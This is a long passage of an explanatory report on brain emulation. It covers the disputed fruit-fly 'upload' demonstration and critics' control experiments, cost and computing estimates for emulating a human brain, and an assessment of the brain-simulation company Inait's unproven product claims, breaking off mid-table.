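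### Was it an upload?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from supporters of uploading. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he said the company had ignored his most important advice, which was not to announce an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". In a longer statement, he called the video misleading. He said researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that completing one will take many years, possibly decades.

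In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues mainly that the fly's virtual body can hide almost any fault in the brain model. The body has its own walking controllers, which turn even a badly timed signal from the brain model into a normal step. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. Carboncopies wants to know whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and whether the model carries the memories of an individual animal.

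Outside scientists were also unconvinced. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said such a large claim required a full account of the method, and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. That is slightly unfair, because the model has rough estimates of both, though nobody has measured most of the real values.

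When The Verge put the criticism to Andregg, he stood by his claim. He said that Eon had never called the fly a perfect replica and that uploading comes in "different levels". He also said the fly was conscious "in a limited sense", but the demonstration did not test this. Shiu was more cautious. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

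A co-founder who still advises Eon has made a better case for the work, describing the fly as a partial upload whose brain steers the body much as a player steers a video game character. A simulation that combined the connectome with identical, crude neurons could have produced nothing like an animal's behaviour. Because it did produce some such behaviour, the co-founder argues, more of the brain's function may lie in its wiring than sceptics thought, and emulation may be easier than they expected.

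This is a good argument, but the evidence for it was already in the 2024 model, which predicted the results of experiments on living flies, and the video added little. If "partial upload" covers any model built on a connectome, then the 2024 model was one too, and Eon had no new upload to announce. Eon's simulated fly does not meet even the minimum standard for an emulation set by Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires a model to represent the diversity of cell types. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. An upload would also have to preserve what made the scanned fly different from other flies, and Eon reported no test of that.

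Eon next wants to build a full emulation of a mouse brain within two years, according to The Verge, which would mean by early 2028. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has mapped all their connections. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to take the pictures, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software is reducing the cost of correction, and more microscopes could shorten the five years. But Eon would also need to measure how the neurons behave and then test the model against real mice, so a two-year schedule is not realistic.

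### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) makes the critics' point more memorably by describing a virtual animal with the brain of *C. elegans* and the body of a fruit fly. The work came from Bing Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington. Eon had approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration in early 2025, but they did not end up working together. Brunton's team began its own project that December and rushed out the results after Eon's video appeared.

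The brain was a model of the worm's 302 neurons, with connections based on its real wiring. The fly body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs.

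The team trained only this output network and left the worm's synapses unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network through trial and error to earn more reward, and rewarded the network for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the sphinx walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs.

Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about either animal from the model. The output network had learned to turn almost any varied enough activity into walking, and they expected a randomly connected network to work just as well as the worm's brain.

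Lifelike movement is good evidence for a brain model only if a wrong model would have failed to produce it. The sphinx walked even though it had the wrong brain. In the 2024 sugar experiment, by contrast, the shuffled brains failed 99 times out of 100. In The Transmitter's report, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were linked to the NeuroMechFly body the way Eon linked its model. Eon has not published a comparison that would rule this out.

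The journal eLife judged the evidence for the main claim of *The digital sphinx* to be solid, but the three reviewers whose comments accompany the paper had reservations. One pointed out that the team never ran the obvious control, which was to replace the worm's connectome with a random or shuffled one. The team's claim that a random network would do equally well is therefore only a prediction, which is an awkward gap in a paper about rigour.

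Two reviewers doubted that the worm's brain was as irrelevant as it looked. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, and walking is also rhythmic, so the output network may have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to move legs. If so, the same approach might fail for less repetitive behaviour, such as navigating by sight. One of the reviewers also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless without already knowing that the brain came from a worm, a question the paper does not answer.

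These objections bear on what the worm's wiring contributed, but lifelike walking is still not evidence of emulation, because even a sphinx that used the worm's rhythm would not contain a fly's brain. The experiment refutes Eon's claim less directly, because Eon described linking brain and body by hand, although The Transmitter reports that the company also used deep reinforcement learning. In both systems, a part outside the connectome had learned to walk by imitating real flies.

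The same criticism applies to other models that use training to fill in missing biology. Training can still be useful if the developers include proper comparisons. In one such study, researchers trained a controller laid out like the fly's connectome to move a virtual fly, and it needed less training than networks with other layouts. That suggests the fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to move like a fly, but it does not show that the trained controller works like a fly's brain.

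### The male fly plays Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a connectome of a male fruit fly that includes the ventral nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, and calls it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. Other accounts give 166,700 neurons and about 25 million connections. There are fewer connections than synapses because each pair of connected neurons counts as one connection, however many synapses they share.

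Modellers now had a continuous path from the senses through the brain to the motor neurons, which Eon had lacked. Within days, hobbyists had connected the male fly's brain to video games. In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons, and the program translated the resulting activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a learning signal, according to the developer's post quoted by Gizmodo (2026). Another programmer used the connectome to play Super Mario 64. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes Mario hopping and running straight into walls. Hobbyists also made versions for Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

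Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version said it was overtrained on one music track and could not play others, so it was making little use of its visual input. Some projects trained a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome, while others adjusted the connectome's connection strengths with the standard training method for artificial networks. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in such cases.

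Without such training, the fly brain did badly. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes how a programmer set the male connectome to play Pong and found that it did not learn. This is unsurprising, because a connectome does not include rules for how synapses change. Unless the programmer adds a learning rule, stimulating a dopamine neuron sends a few extra spikes through the network without producing any learning. Flies also did not evolve to play Pong, so even a perfect emulation might lose.

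One hobby project did feed movement back to the simulated brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that uses the settings from the 2024 model, takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. The machine's motion sensors send signals to the neurons that a fly uses for balance and for sensing its legs. But the program reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to one speed for each side, and the machine's mechanical linkages produce the steps.

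Simulating a fly at this level of detail also takes little computing power. On a gaming graphics card, the simulation ran at about one and a half times the speed of a real fly. Insect simulations that use point neurons are limited by a lack of biological data rather than computing power.

Mineault argues that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring determines much of what flies do, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model that works from wiring alone in a fly may therefore do much worse in a larger animal such as a mouse.

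### A convincing test

In a better demonstration, the developers would connect the model's motor neurons to the muscles that those neurons control in a real fly, which the male connectome makes more feasible. They would fix the strength of these connections before testing any behaviour, then run the same body with a shuffled connectome and with a simple script. If either did as well as the real wiring, the behaviour would not count as evidence for the brain model.

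They would also compare activity inside the model with recordings from living flies in situations not used to build it. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation should reproduce this during free movement and fail in the same way as a real fly when an experimenter silences part of the circuit.

Neither test would establish an upload, because a good model of an average fly could pass both. To test whether a model reproduces an individual fly, researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a second, then scan their brains and build a model of each fly. Someone who did not know how each fly was trained would offer both smells to each model and record which one it avoided. A model with no trace of its fly's memory would match that fly's training half the time, so the chance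 of ten such models all matching would be 1 in 1,024.

No one has done this for a fly or even a worm. A model could also pass by preserving old memories without being able to form new ones. To form new memories, it would need the fly's update rules, which a scan of dead tissue does not reveal.

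## What emulating one human brain would take

To emulate a human brain, engineers would have to preserve it, slice or expand it, photograph it, trace its neurons, work out how each neuron behaves, run the model and test it. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed these stages as of September 2025, and Schons has since estimated the cost and timeline of the whole project. Scanning would be enormously expensive, but it mainly requires more and faster microscopes. Computers big enough to run a fairly simple emulation already exist. The least understood stage is working out how neurons behave, especially how they change as a person learns.

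### Slicing and photographing

Every method that can show all of a brain's synapses destroys the brain. Technicians pump chemical fixatives through its blood vessels around the time of death, then remove the brain and cut it into pieces small enough for their equipment. Nobody could survive this, and a team that forgot to record something important could not go back and record it.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium to make cell membranes stand out, then cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The microscope scans each slice, and software stacks the images into a three-dimensional picture made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so each voxel should measure about 10 nanometres a side.

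The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. They reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once changes of sample and other downtime count. At the higher rate, one microscope covers in a year

200 million voxels a second × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 voxels

One microscope can image about 6.3 cubic millimetres of brain a year at 10^15 voxels per cubic millimetre. Imaging a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would therefore take about 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 microscopes. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

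To finish in ten years, a project would need 19,000 of these microscopes. At an assumed $5 million each, they would cost $95 billion, and maintaining them would cost about as much again every three to five years. Real projects may be slower. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes for a ten-year human scan. Extrapolating from a current American project, they estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, about three times as many microscope-years as the calculation above gives for a mouse brain.

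The largest piece of human brain yet mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, removed during a patient's epilepsy surgery. The sample is about 0.00008% of a whole brain, which has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in one place, which is right for a slightly larger brain, and 0.000001% in another, which is about 80 times too small. Imaging the sample produced 1.4 petabytes of images, in which software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. When the researchers first released the map, they had fully checked only 104 of the cells.

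At two bytes per voxel, images of a whole human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

X-ray imaging is much faster. An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged a cubic millimetre per minute at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. At that speed, one beam could image a whole human brain in a little over two years. The resolution of 300 nanometres is good enough to locate cells and long fibres but not to identify individual synapses.

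### Expanding the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue before imaging it. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells in water and pulls the cells' molecules apart. Once the tissue has grown 16-fold in each direction, an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses that it would otherwise blur. Technicians can also dye particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, which electron microscope images hardly show.

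In 2025, researchers using a method called LICONN imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would image 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and imaging a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, nearly five times as many as with electron microscopes.

The microscopes are far cheaper, however, and could be much faster. One design, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its resolution is still too low to trace every neuron. If engineers could match LICONN's detail at that speed, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Buying enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost roughly $3–4 billion.

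Nobody has built such a system, and this figure leaves out labour and tissue preparation. Swelling the brain 16-fold in each direction would multiply its volume by about 4,100, producing about five cubic metres of gel. Technicians would have to process the gel in small pieces without losing or distorting any. Each further round of dyes would require photographing all of it again. Even so, expansion could plausibly make scanning more than ten times cheaper than with today's electron microscopes.

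### Tracing 86 billion neurons

Software then has to follow each neuron through the images. At a slice thickness of 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and some axons run from the cortex to the lower spine. A single mistake can split a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour, so people check the results. This checking, called proofreading, has been the most expensive part of recent projects.

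Researchers paid about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, at today's prices, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a human brain would cost

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

Even that is probably too low for current methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. Proofreading just the nearby axon branches of one mouse cortical neuron can take 40 hours. To map a human brain for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the full cost to one cent per neuron, 10,000 times less than in zebrafish.

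Software is bringing the cost down quickly. Google's PATHFINDER, announced in 2025, scores whether joining two fragments would make a plausible neuron, and it increased proofreading speed 84-fold on good images. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. If a person paid $10 an hour had to supervise throughout, wages would come to $74 million for the mouse and about $180 billion for the human. A mouse connectome therefore looks affordable with PATHFINDER, but a human one would need software that works almost without supervision.

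E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, so that each neuron produces its own combination, or barcode. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour labelling.

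Eighteen markers give only about 262,000 combinations, or barcodes, so about 330,000 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Twenty-five markers would give 34 million, and only about one neuron in 8,000 would connect to another with the same barcode. Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. The cells have to make the proteins while they are alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. The best virus for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

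Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and automatic proofreading could produce a complete mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures are far below the billions that experts expected in 2023.

### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons can affect each other, but not how much or in what way. The same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptors. In the fruit fly model, glutamate always inhibits, while in a mammal's brain it mostly excites. Hormones and neuropeptides can change how a whole circuit behaves without altering its wiring. Researchers have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but have sensors to track only 12 to 15 neuromodulators of any type in living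 tissue.

Recording the neurons helps, but it isn't enough to show which neurons drive which. If two neurons usually fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to stimulate one neuron and see how others respond. Researchers can do this in animals, but not yet in a living human brain, by using optogenetics, which adds genes that make chosen neurons respond to light.

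Recordings from mammals are also very incomplete. The largest from a mouse cover about a million neurons, little more than 1% of its brain, at two images a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In one of the largest studies of its kind in people, surgeons recorded 596 neurons from eight patients, at most about 100 at a time and usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.

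They therefore propose learning to predict function from structure. Researchers would record an animal's neurons, scan the same animal's brain, and train a model to infer each neuron's behaviour from its shape, synapses and molecules. They could then apply the model to a human brain that nobody had recorded. Some evidence suggests this could work. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength quite well. But the rules may differ between species. Neurons in macaque cortex receive a fifth to a half as many synapses as those in mouse cortex, so researchers would have to check any model fitted to mice against living human tissue removed during surgery.

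### Update rules

Neuroscientists understand the brain's fast responses best. They can inject a current into a neuron through an electrode and measure the result within milliseconds, and they have had good equations for spikes since 1952. They can also study how synapses strengthen or weaken over a few seconds by recording from two connected cells.

Lasting changes are much harder to study. Synapses change strength over minutes to days, and the wiring changes over days to weeks. These processes involve chains of chemical reactions, and often the production of new proteins, inside tiny compartments of the cell. Modellers have rules that reproduce how synapses respond to standard experimental stimulation, but nobody knows how well these rules describe a brain during ordinary behaviour.

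A scan doesn't reveal the rules by which synapses change, because it captures a single moment. It might show that a synapse is large, but not whether it grew yesterday or in childhood, what caused it to grow, or what would make it shrink. Scanning a second brain at a later stage doesn't solve the problem, because that brain started with different synapses. Ideally, researchers would follow the same synapses for weeks while recording the signals that reach them, but the methods that show every synapse work only on dead tissue.

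Researchers could instead grow human neurons in dishes, expose them to different signals and chemicals, and destroy them at different times to see what had changed. At an assumed $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million, and 100 million would cost $10 billion. No one knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

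Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can leave someone able to hold a conversation but unable to remember it the next day. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem normal in a short test but fail to learn, or gradually turn into someone quite different.

Engineers could avoid the problem by leaving out lasting changes in the brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues do in their computing estimates. If everything else were right, such an emulation might recognise faces, recall its childhood, understand a question and solve a short problem. Engineers could restart it repeatedly from the same state, which would be very useful for experiments. But it could not get to know a new colleague, learn a skill or keep track of a long project. It would be more impaired than Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories of events after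 brain surgery in 1953 but still improved at drawing tasks with practice.

Chatbots usually run with fixed connection strengths, and they can still do useful work by keeping track of a task in a long text record. An emulation without lasting plasticity could read notes in the same way, but it would have to reread them constantly because it could probably hold new information for only seconds or minutes. It would therefore fall short of AGI on any job that people learn by doing.

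### Three different questions about computing power

Estimates of the computing power of a human brain differ enormously, partly because researchers are estimating different things. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate the brain at various levels of detail. Most of their estimates run from 10^15 FLOP/s for coarse models to 10^30 for molecular ones.

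Zanichelli and colleagues asked what it would take to run one particular design in real time. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and each synapse can tire or strengthen over a few seconds. The program updates everything 10,000 times a second. In their data, a neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second and a synapse 80,000:

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 0.03 × 10^19 FLOP/s

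170 trillion synapses × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what the brain does, by any method. He wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

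| | FLOP/s | What the computer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^30 | Simulate the brain at a chosen level of detail |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^19 | Run five-compartment neurons and simple synapses in real time |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | Perform tasks as well as a brain, by any method |

Carlsmith's figure is 14,000 times lower than that of Zanichelli and colleagues, but the two are compatible because an emulation has to calculate what every synapse does, whether or not it matters to the task, while a program that only has to do the task can use any shortcut that works. Guillen's Pentium can likewise be emulated without simulating its transistors. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s might therefore be able to run an AGI but not a brain emulation.

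There is no exact figure for how much computing a brain does, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says one could count an operation each time a neuron might fire, count one each time a synapse might, or count the operations a detailed cellular model needs. It uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 floating-point operations per second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a rough unit, which could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

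### Why memory matters more than speed

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. The chip multiplies large matrices much faster, but updating scattered synapses is a different kind of work. At 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, an emulation would need about 210,000 of these chips.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because a synapse does little until a spike arrives. The program can wait for the next spike and then calculate in one step how the synapse has changed since the last one. Human neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. At one spike a second and about 100 operations per spike, all the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Adding the neurons brings the total to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which fewer than 5,000 H100s running at full speed could supply. Guillen counted on the same shortcut for CCortex, but this estimate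 uses a more realistic firing rate.

Quiet synapses still take up memory. Storing a synapse's target, its strength and the state of its short-term changes takes about 16 bytes, and the additional values for long-term learning might double that. Using less precise numbers where possible could bring it back to about 20:

170 trillion synapses × 20 bytes = 3.4 petabytes

3.4 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 ≈ 40,000 chips

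If engineers could delete the weakest three-quarters of the synapses without changing the emulation's behaviour, about 10,000 chips would be enough. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, so a reasonable range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Schons's own figure of 20,000, which assumes very simple neurons, falls within it. The AI company xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

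Moving the data remains difficult. Reading all the synapses 10,000 times a second, at 16 bytes each, would take the combined memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s. Reading only the synapses that receive spikes cuts this by a factor of thousands, but chips still have to exchange spikes quickly, and this exchange slowed the Fudan simulation. Memory and connections have also improved less than processors. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,000 times the speed of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory.

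These estimates could be far too low. A human brain could have anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and the upper figure would raise the number of chips needed from 40,000 to nearly 250,000. If each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 450,000 H100s, and processing speed would again be a serious obstacle.

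For the five-compartment design, though, computing power is no longer the main barrier. Engineers could fill a large AI cluster with randomly connected neurons today, but they do not know the correct values for 170 trillion synapses or the rules for changing them.

### Small animals first

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, where they can hope to record most of the neurons, map the wiring and measure important molecules in the same individual. They could then remove details from a model one at a time to see which matter. Meanwhile, engineers would develop cheaper scanning and better computing for mammals. A mouse would be the first test of whether researchers can predict function from structure in a brain too large to record completely.

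A zebrafish project by researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google comes closest to this plan. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a larva as it responded to various tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The recordings form a public test called ZAPBench, which measures how well a model predicts 30 seconds of activity from the preceding ten. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the full connectome in 2026.

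Predicting neural activity is a useful test, but a model can pass it without being an emulation. In 2025 researchers trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos even though it contained no map of the mouse's wiring. Developers therefore also need silencing experiments like those on flies, which they could hardly do on people. They could ask a human emulation questions, but they might have to run it for months or years to find out whether it learned and aged normally.

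Schons's estimates assume that each stage succeeds before the next begins:

| Emulation | Cost | Date | With his margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million | 2029 to 2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic, and they are. He estimates that mapping the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so emulating a brain for tens of billions depends on scanning becoming much cheaper. That seems achievable, given how fast costs have fallen. The dates are harder to defend, because Schons says an emulation must include plasticity, and researchers still have no method for measuring its rules across a mammal's brain. The field is also tiny, with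 fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some stages, but not the whole process. AI can trace neurons and suggest experiments, but technicians still have to wait for gels to set and cells to grow, and each stage depends on the one before.

The first human emulation would probably be a generic human brain rather than an upload of someone. Schons expects developers to combine data from many people, so the emulation would have no particular person's memories. To upload a person, developers would have to scan that person's own brain well enough to recover its synapse strengths, and they would have only one chance to do it.

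## Inait and the money behind brain simulation

Most brain simulations have depended on research grants. Inait, a Blue Brain spin-off in Lausanne, wants to make money from them by selling AI based on digital brain tissue. Its name is a pun on "innate". Henry Markram founded the company with Kamila Markram, his wife and fellow neuroscientist, and Steve Koltes, a co-founder of the private equity firm CVC.

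The startup.ch directory entry *INAIT SA* dates the company to November 2016, while Markram dates its work from 2018. In January 2026 he told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that Inait had raised an initial $65 million and spent about seven years in "deep stealth". The sum is consistent with Startupticker.ch's earlier report of more than 50 million Swiss francs from two rounds in 2018 and 2020. The claim of stealth is less convincing, because by 2023 Inait had over 40 staff and several products, and had won first prize at the Swiss Insurance Awards for Bumpt, a program that assesses damage to cars.

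BiopharmaTrend's *Microsoft and Inait to Develop Brain-Inspired AI for Finance and Robotics* (2025) reports a much larger figure from Inait, which says its technology rests on $300 million in funding and research by 1,100 scientists and engineers. Markram gives the same headcount for Blue Brain, so most of the $300 million was probably public money for that project.

On 18 March 2025 Inait and Microsoft agreed to develop and sell products together, starting with finance and robotics. Inait's software would run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's announcement mentions no payment or investment. In 2024 Microsoft had joined a $675 million funding round for the robotics company Figure AI, according to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft and Swiss start-up to commercialise AI digital brain tech* (2025). That round raised ten times as much as Inait had raised in total.

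### What Inait says it took from the brain

Blue Brain's tissue models never learned a task, so Inait had to add a way of teaching them. The company says it has a "neural code" for turning data into brain activity and back, and a "Causal Learning Rule" that changes the digital brain as it gains experience. GOTO Copenhagen's *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*, the summary of a talk Inait gave in October 2025, compares this rule to backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Inait keeps its rule secret. Anyone can get Blue Brain's software free from the Open Brain Institute, so if the learning rule works, it is probably the most valuable thing the company owns.

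Markram argues that today's AI learns correlations by observing the world, whereas an animal learns what causes what by acting in it. The difference matters in forecasting. An electricity company can predict tomorrow's demand from past correlations with the weather, as long as its customers behave as before. If it changes its prices, the old data may not show how customers will react. But Markram draws the contrast too sharply, because AI trained by reinforcement learning also acts and learns from the results. The network that made a worm's brain walk in a fly's body learned this way.

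He also says that causal AI is transparent because people can trace the causes behind a decision. A programmer can trace each spike in any simulated network back to earlier spikes, but turning millions of such steps into a reason that a bank could give a customer is a separate problem. Inait has published no evidence that it has solved that problem.

Inait expects its models to learn faster and use less energy than existing AI, according to The Decoder's *Human Brain Project founder develops 'digital brains' with Microsoft*. The energy claim is hard to reconcile with Blue Brain's detailed neurons, which need far more computing than point neurons. On ordinary cloud computers, a digital brain could save energy only if it needed far fewer neurons or far less training than its competitors, or if Inait had removed most of the biological detail.

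### What it sells

Markram described three products to The Innovator:

- **FutureComplete** makes forecasts, which he compared to extending a spreadsheet into the future. Inait began trials with energy companies, banks and manufacturers in January 2026.
- **Cognition Complete** is meant to make decisions as well as predictions. Markram promised a first version by June 2026.
- **Behavior Complete** is meant to control robots, cars and drones that keep learning as they work. He expected to release it in early 2027.

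Each system would be limited to a set domain. One that managed a supply chain could keep getting better at that job but could not move into other work. Markram presents this as a safety feature and says robots sent to mine asteroids would need wider limits. Inait describes its long-term goal as AGI, but a program that manages one supply chain is narrow AI, even if its design draws on the brain.

### How much biology is in the products

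Inait's patents give the best view of how it uses digital brains. Justia's *Patents Assigned to INAIT SA* lists 18 US patents granted between January 2023 and August 2025. Five cover fairly conventional image processing, such as marking visible wear on a 3D model of an object, which would suit Bumpt. The other 13 concern activity in recurrent networks, where signals can loop back to the neurons they came from. Several of them describe versions of one method:

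1. The program feeds data, such as readings from two sensors, into a recurrent network.
2. It checks the network's activity for a list of patterns and writes down a digit for each, showing whether the pattern appeared.
3. It passes the digits to another program, often a second neural network trained to interpret them.

The patterns come from Blue Brain's research. Working with the mathematicians Kathryn Hess and Ran Levi, the project found large numbers of "directed cliques" in its digital tissue, as EPFL's *Pioneering Algebraic Topology in the Blue Brain Project* describes. A directed clique is a group of neurons that are all connected to each other in a consistent order. In a clique of three neurons, for example, A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. Hess and Levi are named as inventors on some of Inait's patents.

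This is a real link between the brain models and the company's technology, but it doesn't show whether the biology is useful. If a trained network reads the digits, it may do well with almost any source of varied activity, as the output network in the worm–fly experiment probably did. Inait could check this by shuffling the connections in its digital brain, retraining the network that reads the digits, and comparing the results.

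A patent dispute suggests that Inait's digital brains are close to Blue Brain's published ones. Inait applied to patent a way of building a network that mimics brain tissue by setting the number, direction and strength of its connections, how they respond to a spike, and how often they fail. In November 2025 a US examiner rejected the main claims because Markram's own 2015 article on the rat column had already described all this, according to Prosecution Insights' *Constructing and Operating an Artificial Recurrent Neural Network*. The rejection was not final, and it concerned whether the method was new, not whether it worked. The examiner's reasoning was weakest on training, because he treated the article's remarks about plasticity as a description of how to train the network, although the synapses in the 2015 column could not undergo lasting changes.

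The products also contain much ordinary AI. Bumpt combined knowledge from brain models with existing deep learning, and Inait's "Fusion AI" combines digital brains with language models and several standard types of neural network. In a company description copied by the business directory ensun, Inait says that when the benefits of "natural intelligence" don't justify the cost, it builds the product with general AI and spins it out. A successful Inait product would therefore not by itself be evidence that digital brains work.

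### No independent results

On its Microsoft marketplace page for FutureComplete, Inait promises "transparent predictions you can trust" and attributes them to physically accurate simulations of digital brains. The page includes no accuracy figures or customer names. As of December 2026, there are no known independent tests of Inait's brain-based products and no published results from customers. The insurance award is the closest thing to an outside assessment, but its judges assessed a car inspection tool.

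Forecasting is one of the easiest kinds of AI to test, which makes the lack of published results more noticeable. Inait could publish forecasts of electricity demand before the outcomes are known, then compare their accuracy with that of standard methods and of its own system without the digital brain. It also has an in-house trading program, Honma, which it credits with "highly competitive returns". Several years of audited returns would be better evidence than that description, though even a good record might be partly luck. Companies often keep trial results private, so the lack of results doesn't show that the products fail, but outsiders have no reason yet to believe Markram's statement that Inait has solved how the brain learns cause and effect.

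### Who has paid for brain simulation

Inait's investors are unusual in paying for brain simulation mainly as a route to AI products. Most of the money has come from governments, which had other aims:

| Who paid | Project | Dates | Sum | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos Guillen | CCortex | From 2003 | Not known | Algorithms to patent |
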